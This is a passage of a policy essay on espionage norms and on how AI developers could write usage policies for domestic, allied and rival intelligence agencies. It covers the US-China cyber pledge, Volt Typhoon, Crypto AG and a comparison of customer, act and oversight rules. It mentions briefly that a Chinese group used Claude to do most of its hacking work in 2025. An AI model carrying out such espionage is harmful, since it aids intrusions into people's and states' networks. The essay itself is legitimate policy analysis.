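Reciprocity restrains a state only if the target can respond in a way that state would dislike. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases and to hold high-level talks twice a year to review those answers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

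The bargain was lopsided because the United States, by its own account, gave up no spying. In remarks reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, Obama said that the country did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain. It could offer China mainly relief from prosecutions and threatened sanctions.

The best figures on what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It studied 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, and found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. A long break-in seems to count in every month it lasted, since otherwise the monthly figures would quickly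 add up to more than 262.

By July 2015, two months before the agreement, the count had therefore already fallen by more than 40%. It fell the rest of the way by the following May. FireEye noticed a particular drop before Xi's September visit to Washington and suggested that China may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. The agreement cannot have started the decline, though it may still have had some effect.

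Observers disagree about why Chinese cyberattacks declined. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials credited American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014. FireEye cited that pressure too, along with public exposure of Chinese hacking, Xi's reorganisation of the army, and his campaign against officials who used state resources for themselves. On FireEye's account, some hackers stopped because their own government no longer wanted them stealing for personal gain. FireEye could see only its customers' networks and a few other sources, so it could also have missed more careful hackers.

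Some theft continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected data on navigation software, which could help either a navy or a manufacturer. FireEye acknowledged that it is hard to tell economic espionage from ordinary espionage without knowing who uses the data. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with stealing companies' technology in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said that this broke the pledge.

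The understanding shows that threats of retaliation can support a norm as well as erode one. But revelations about a state's own spying can weaken its position. FireEye thought Snowden's disclosures had complicated American efforts to rebuke China. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Five overlooked costs of the NSA surveillance flap*, the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit was too subtle to come across amid the uproar.

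AI may make a pledge about the purpose of spying even harder to check. When hackers have to choose which files are worth a person's time, their choices reveal something about what they want. If a model can sort the files, hackers can take everything, and what they take reveals less about their purpose. This is a reasonable inference, but no published case yet demonstrates it.

### Volt Typhoon and the move towards sabotage

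Traditional spies want the target's systems to keep working, because a broken system produces no more secrets. American officials believe that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, has a different aim. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that since mid-2021 the group has broken into infrastructure on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases.

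In May 2023, Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. By February 2024, American agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. Their joint advisory with allies, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2024), lists communications, energy, transport and water among the group's targets. It calls the choice of targets "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". A water company, for example, has few secrets that a foreign ministry would want. The American transport security agency (TSA, 2024) described a wider shift in Chinese hacking from espionage to preparing for attacks.

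The conclusion about sabotage is an inference from targets and behaviour, and Bamber and Shelley still call the operation an espionage campaign. This ambiguity is itself dangerous, because a defender who finds an intruder in a power company's network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack, and has good reason to assume the worst.

Exposure did not stop Volt Typhoon. In *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group hid behind a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices and got into hundreds of infrastructure networks. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States lacks a credible way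 to deter such operations, which suggests that reciprocity isn't restraining them either.

In 2024 Lorna Mahlock, then a senior American cyber commander, expected others to copy China's Volt Typhoon hacks (Demarest, 2024, *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says*). Her prediction is hard to test because China may not have set the precedent. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive software in Russia's power grid.

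The history of Crypto AG is clearer evidence that spies imitate one another. After European intelligence services learned of Hagelin's arrangement with the Americans, some wanted one of their own. In 1967 the French offered to buy the company jointly with the Germans. If an AI developer secretly grants the NSA an exception, other agencies could likewise ask for at least as much.

AI developers could make the move towards sabotage easier. Keeping hidden access to hundreds of networks takes skilled staff, and the Chinese group that spied with Claude in 2025 had the model do most of its work. Volt Typhoon is not evidence that AI developers caused the move, because it began before today's AI models existed.

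### The case for tolerating espionage and helping with it

Some spying makes states safer, and restraints that are too strong would prevent it. Baker (2003) argues in *Tolerance of International Espionage* that governments would rarely sign security treaties if they could not spy on one another. Official inspections happen on a schedule, so a cheat can prepare for them. Satellites also pass overhead at predictable times, and India used this to hide its preparations for a nuclear test in the 1990s. Satellites also can't show what is inside buildings or what a leader intends.

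Spying fills these gaps, and Baker thinks it makes weaker treaties worth signing. A government whose politicians refuse to admit foreign inspectors can accept light inspections on both sides and rely on its spies to catch cheating. Knowing what the other side wants also helps negotiators reach a deal. Allies can act on shared intelligence, as Italy did in October 2003 when it seized nuclear equipment bound for Libya after a tip from Britain and the United States. Spying can also warn of an attack. In 1962, CIA reports and spy planes revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

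On this view, a developer that helps an agency read its backlog may prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding. The argument also applies to rivals, because Americans too would be safer if China's analysts could reliably see that the United States was not about to attack. Baker's reasoning therefore gives little support to helping only one side.

Baker supports his theory with examples but does not test it by comparing treaties, and spies fail in some of his examples. He thinks effective espionage might have exposed North Korea's secret nuclear programme years before the country revealed it in 2002, but nobody confronted North Korea in time. Fear of spies can also make conflict more likely. Engelsberg Ideas describes how Soviet panic about British espionage led to a brief war scare in 1927.

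Still, the claim that spying helps verify treaties is among the better supported in this debate. The law professor Steven Ratner notes that international law expressly allows some spying for this purpose, according to the University of Michigan Law School. Verifying treaties is a much better reason to watch missile factories and foreign ministries than to read a million ordinary people's messages, and it is no reason to plant software in a water plant.

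Another argument for helping is that if every developer that insists on limits refuses, agencies will buy only from less careful companies, and the remaining norms may erode faster. Agencies do find replacements, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic's refusal and Israeli defence units did after Microsoft's.

These cases show that agencies can switch suppliers, but not that a careful supplier makes an agency behave better. The NSA's reported agreement to keep Mythos away from Americans' data would be a good example of that if both sides signed it. Crypto AG is a discouraging case. Juerg Spoerndli, an engineer there for 16 years who came to suspect the truth, sometimes told himself that it might be better for "the good guys in the United States" to know what dictators were doing. He now calls that "a cheap self-excuse", and his presence did not limit what the CIA did with the machines.

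## How could one usage policy cover domestic, allied and rival agencies?

A written rule might restrain an agency better than an uneasy engineer like Spoerndli, but whoever drafts it has to choose whether it depends on who the customer is, what the agency does and to whom, or who authorises and checks the work. Developers already mix these approaches. OpenAI, for example, bans an activity, domestic surveillance, and reportedly also excludes a specific customer, the NSA.

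### Three ways to write the rule

The clauses below are illustrations, not any developer's actual terms.

A usage policy that sets its rules by customer might read, "Intelligence agencies of the United States and the listed allies may use the model for any work their own law permits. No other state's agencies may use it."

A salesperson can apply this clause in minutes. But it doesn't limit what the listed agencies do, so they can target a reporter's email as freely as a missile base's radio traffic.

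A policy organized by act could read: "No agency may use the model to steal commercial secrets for a company, to recruit anyone by threats or sexual deception, or to profile a person without evidence that this particular person is involved in violence, spying or military work. An agency may use the model to enter a computer system only to reach someone about whom it has such evidence, and only without disrupting civilian services."

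This clause protects people no matter who is spying on them. Its weakness is that it does not depend on what else the customer does, so a developer could help China's Ministry of State Security with anything it does not forbid.

A policy based on oversight could read, "An agency may use the model only if a body outside its control can inspect all of that use. A judge or an equally independent body must first approve each operation that targets a person or enters a computer system, wherever the people affected live."

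Here the developer relies on people who can see the agency's files. But even an independent court applies the law it is given, so it might approve a cruel operation because the legislature had made it legal.

### Six requests, three customers

Suppose three agencies make the same six requests. The first is the NSA, or the CIA when the request involves recruiting a source. The second belongs to a hypothetical ally with the same laws as the United States, except that a judge must approve each operation against a person or network, at home or abroad. The third is China's Ministry of State Security.

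The journalist works in Nairobi and has interviewed militia leaders, but nobody has evidence she has done anything wrong. The location search covers everyone who visited a certain embassy. The agency wants to enter the telephone network to listen to one general's calls. The false persona is a consultant who offers paid work to an engineer at a missile factory.

Each cell gives the verdict for the American agency, then the ally, then the Chinese ministry.

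| Request | By customer | By act | By oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate intercepted military messages | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / no |
| Profile a foreign journalist | Yes / yes / no | No / no / no | No / if approved / no |
| Steal trade secrets for a national company | No / no / no | No / no / no | No / no / no |
| Search purchased location data that includes citizens | Yes / yes / no | No / no / no | No / if approved / no |
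| Enter a foreign telephone network | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / yes | No / if approved / no |
| Create a false persona to recruit a source | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / yes | No / if approved / no |

All three rules forbid stealing trade secrets, but some do so less firmly than others. The American ban on spying for companies' commercial advantage is in an executive order. If a president revoked that order, the customer rule would permit the theft, but the act rule would still forbid it.

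The act rule is most awkward when applied to the telephone network. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered several American phone companies' systems and targeted the phones of people in both presidential campaigns. A developer with only an act rule could have helped with a narrower version of that operation, aimed at one American general. Export law might well forbid such help, so a developer could hardly adopt the act rule without also excluding some customers.

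The oversight rule is harder for American agencies to meet than for the ally, because no judge approves individual foreign targets under section 702, collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 or purchases of location data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that officials need a warrant to compel a company to hand over even a short location history. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), agencies maintain that they need no warrant to buy such data.

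A developer could require every request to satisfy all three rules. The American agencies would then get help only with the translation, and they would probably buy from someone else. A more workable policy would accept inspection after the fact when the target is a foreign state's armed forces or government, but require a judge's approval in advance when the target is a private person. The NSA could then listen to the general but could not profile the journalist, because the act rule requires evidence against her even if a judge approves.

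### The fullest published draft

A former Google DeepMind employee has published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, written with Google in mind. It mainly sets rules for what agencies may do with AI, supported by internal review, and it covers foreign agencies as well as American ones. One of its two standards requires human control over the use of force. The other forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people without specific grounds to investigate them. If an AI system flags someone, a human must find independent facts before the agency may keep investigating that person.

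The draft would stop the profile of the journalist and the search for embassy visitors, but it barely covers the other requests. It lists translation and cyber work among contracts that would normally go ahead without prior review, and neither standard mentions trade secrets or false personas. To cover all espionage, a developer would need to add rules on all of these.

### Defining the words

Executive Order 12333 defines foreign intelligence so broadly that it includes information about the activities of any foreign person, such as the Nairobi journalist's holiday plans. The term can also cover people in the United States. According to Just Security, the Trump administration has designated foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organisations, which could let agencies investigate American groups with even a remote connection to them. During the Vietnam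 War, an Army intelligence programme used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

A developer could instead define foreign intelligence by subject, as information about foreign governments, armed forces, weapons, spying or planned violence. It could add that contact with a foreigner does not by itself make someone a legitimate target. An agency that wanted to study a failing foreign bank would then need separate permission, which seems a small burden.

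"Surveillance", by contrast, needs a broad definition, because agencies tend to define it too narrowly. Just Security argues that what matters is whether the government collects and analyzes vast quantities of people's information, however it acquired that information. A definition along those lines might read: "using the model to learn about an identifiable person's movements, contacts, beliefs or communications, whatever the source of the data and even if the agency asks only once". The final clause also closes the gap for single questions in OpenAI's wording.

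The definition should also cover working out who someone is. When an agency masks a name in a report, a language model may be able to infer it from the surrounding details, and Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* notes that this can happen without leaving an obvious record.

A definition this broad would be unworkable as a ban because it covers reading a general's messages. It works better as a trigger for conditions, such as a recorded reason and a judge's approval. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) suggests something similar for information about Americans that turns up incidentally. The contract could either define domestic surveillance to include such information when it is foreseeable, or require set procedures whenever it appears.

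A developer might forbid only "mass" surveillance because it is easier to detect, but that rule would not protect a single journalist whom an agency targets. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by someone at OpenAI, argues that technical safeguards can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect. This is probably right about a search through millions of people's records.

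### Protecting foreigners

In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026) wants the European Union to demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data as Americans' data has. That would help Germans more than Kenyans, whose government has much less bargaining power.

*AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) proposes that companies use international human rights law as a single standard for every government. The advantages of this law are that no developer wrote it and most states have accepted much of it. But states disagree about whether the right to privacy protects people abroad, so the policy would have to say that it does. The policy would also need specific rules, because a sales team cannot easily tell from a treaty whether a surveillance request is "arbitrary".

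The *Framework* has two levels of protection. Agencies would need a judge's order to analyse information about an individual American, or about anyone on American soil, such as a foreign student, even if they collected it while spying on foreigners. For foreigners abroad, they would need only specific grounds and an authorised operation, though the analysis would have to be proportionate and could not start solely from someone's religion, ethnicity or political expression.

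The journalist is still at some risk under these terms, because an agency could cite her calls to militia leaders as specific grounds. Another sentence would help: "Contact with a target in the course of journalism, legal work or medical care is not evidence against anyone."

### When the law or the government changes

On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's national security memorandum on AI and the accompanying framework of safeguards, Just Security reports. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law when they use AI, but does not specify how. A contract that relied on "applicable policy" would have lost most of its detailed AI safeguards that day.

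To avoid this, a developer can attach the rules it relies on to the contract and specify that later changes may add restrictions but not remove them. OpenAI says its Pentagon contract already locks in the law this way. But as Tillipman points out, the government is the first to interpret those rules, and it may change its interpretation even if the wording stays the same.

A change of government is harder to write into a contract. Few agencies would accept a clause that let a company withdraw because it disliked an election result. The clause could instead list events, such as the closure of an oversight body or an agency's refusal to obey a court, that would pause new projects until the developer had reviewed the contract. The same list could apply to every customer, so that the developer would not have to decide under pressure whether an ally is still a democracy.

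### Onward sharing, publication and review

An agency can share access to a model or the results of using it. The *Framework* would require an agency to notify the developer before giving another government body access. Contractors that build the model into their own products would have to accept the same restrictions and impose them on their customers. The requirement for contractors matters because, as Tillipman explains, a developer's contract with the government may not control how an agency uses a model it gets through another company.

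The draft's clause on transfers does not cover finished reports, which agencies share far more often. A policy could require labels on AI-generated conclusions and also forbid partners from using those conclusions as the only ground for an arrest or a strike. The developer would have no contract with those partners, so the agency would have to impose that restriction.

Secrecy rules would allow a developer to publish more than most do. For each exception it grants in a contract, it could state the country, the kind of agency, the ban it has relaxed and the date, without naming any target or method. An enemy would learn very little from an entry such as "A European signals agency may use the model to find flaws in foreign military networks." The agency might still object that the entry reveals what the model can do.

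Internal reports are a weaker substitute. Under the *Framework*, a seven-person board would review contracts that might involve targeting or profiling before the company signed them. Four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that work with government. The board could not block a contract, but AI staff would get a yearly report of how often executives had overruled it. Outsiders would see neither the report nor the board's deliberations. Lawyers would attend the deliberations partly so that a court could not force the company to disclose them.

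*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns Congress that this combination of company and government secrecy can keep evidence from independent auditors and from people harmed by an AI system's mistakes. The draft provides for an auditor acceptable to both the company and the agency when a contract permits all lawful use. A developer could extend this provision to every intelligence contract and publish the number of breaches the auditor finds.

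### Letting staff and the company leave

Staff need a way to refuse work without revealing secrets. Under the *Framework*, an engineer can ask whether a project complies with the standards. If told that executives overruled a finding against it, the engineer can't be forced to continue or penalized for requesting reassignment. An engineer who objects to a project that the board approved is not protected in this way. A simpler policy would let anyone decline intelligence work in advance without giving a reason. Agencies would lose little if staff already on a project had to give reasonable notice before leaving.

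It is harder for the company to leave. Tillipman writes that under ordinary American procurement contracts, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek compensation later. The 2025 AI agreements seem to be more flexible, but a supplier can leave only on the terms it has negotiated. She cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

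Civilian agencies may soon want similar guarantees. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, proposed a clause in early 2026 that would require suppliers to grant an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful government purpose. ARI, an American AI policy group, expresses "grave concerns" about the proposal in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). According to ARI, four civil liberties groups objected that companies would struggle to comply because the way they train their models may rule out some lawful uses.

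The *Framework* would let the company suspend service within 72 hours if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Models on networks the company cannot reach would do only narrow tasks such as translation, under licences that expire after a year. The Pentagon said it feared a sudden suspension by Anthropic, and such a suspension could endanger people who had nothing to do with the breach. A better clause would stop new projects and the disputed use at once, but give the agency a fixed period, supervised by an auditor, to finish work that lives depend on.

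### What each policy costs

A developer can avoid most of this drafting by refusing all intelligence work. Such a ban is easy to publish and needs no secret exceptions or cleared staff. In 2018, Google announced that it would leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI project. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that some AI experts have committed never to work for the Pentagon. It also cites a national commission's view that the Pentagon's bureaucracy makes working with it uneconomic for many start-ups, which would lose little by refusing.

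A leading developer that refused intelligence work would give up its Pentagon contracts and still could not avoid the agencies entirely. DiMolfetta reported that in August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models in connection with the government's testing programme. The developer would therefore have to decide whether safety testing counts as intelligence work. It could still help defenders by reporting software flaws to whoever can fix them. Guariglia wants the government to do the same, because the NSA kept flaws such as EternalBlue secret for its own spying and hostile hackers later exploited them.

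Accepting all lawful work avoids a fight with the home government, but it creates other problems. After OpenAI's Pentagon deal, users organised a boycott that helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Tillipman. Allison-Hope and Levine add that a company that accepts this standard in the United States will find it harder to resist other governments that ask for the same.

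A government's approval does not remove the legal risk either. The *Framework* cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which an appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a military contractor over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The contractor could not escape liability by arguing that it had acted under government direction. No court has yet held an AI developer liable on similar grounds.

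A customer list loses the developer sales in the excluded countries. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The list can be public, and it is the least likely of the three rules to provoke the developer's own government. But the company could still be prosecuted abroad for operations that its own government approved. The list also invites accusations of favouritism. Common Dreams' *No Government AI Spying* accuses Microsoft of exempting the United States while claiming to forbid mass surveillance of civilians "in every country around the world".

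The main drawback of an act rule is likely to be government retaliation. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The GSA's draft would similarly forbid models to refuse work because of a supplier's own policies. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could cost several billion dollars in a year, at least ten times the most its Pentagon contract could have paid. Even after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, Emil Michael insisted the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

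Applying an oversight rule takes time and access to secrets. The developer needs lawyers with security clearances to read authorisations. A small company may be unable to afford these lawyers, and many foreign agencies would refuse to show them the authorisations. The *Framework* limits its reviews to ten working days, with one possible extension of ten more. The records could help the company defend itself in court. But the rule implies that American oversight is inadequate, and an administration that punished Anthropic for narrower criticism might punish the developer for this too.

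Developers would be safer from retaliation if they adopted the same terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, and it expects to join a Pentagon working group with other developers. Competition law may limit how far rivals can coordinate, and any of them could still accept looser terms. Sam Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

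Legislation would bind all of them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should set the limits, and EFF objects to leaving people's privacy to negotiations between companies and the government. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take up the bill. The *Framework* would let a company retire its own standards once Congress passed substantial legislation on the same uses. A policy that also protects foreigners should not expire so easily, because a law written for Americans might not protect the journalist in Nairobi.
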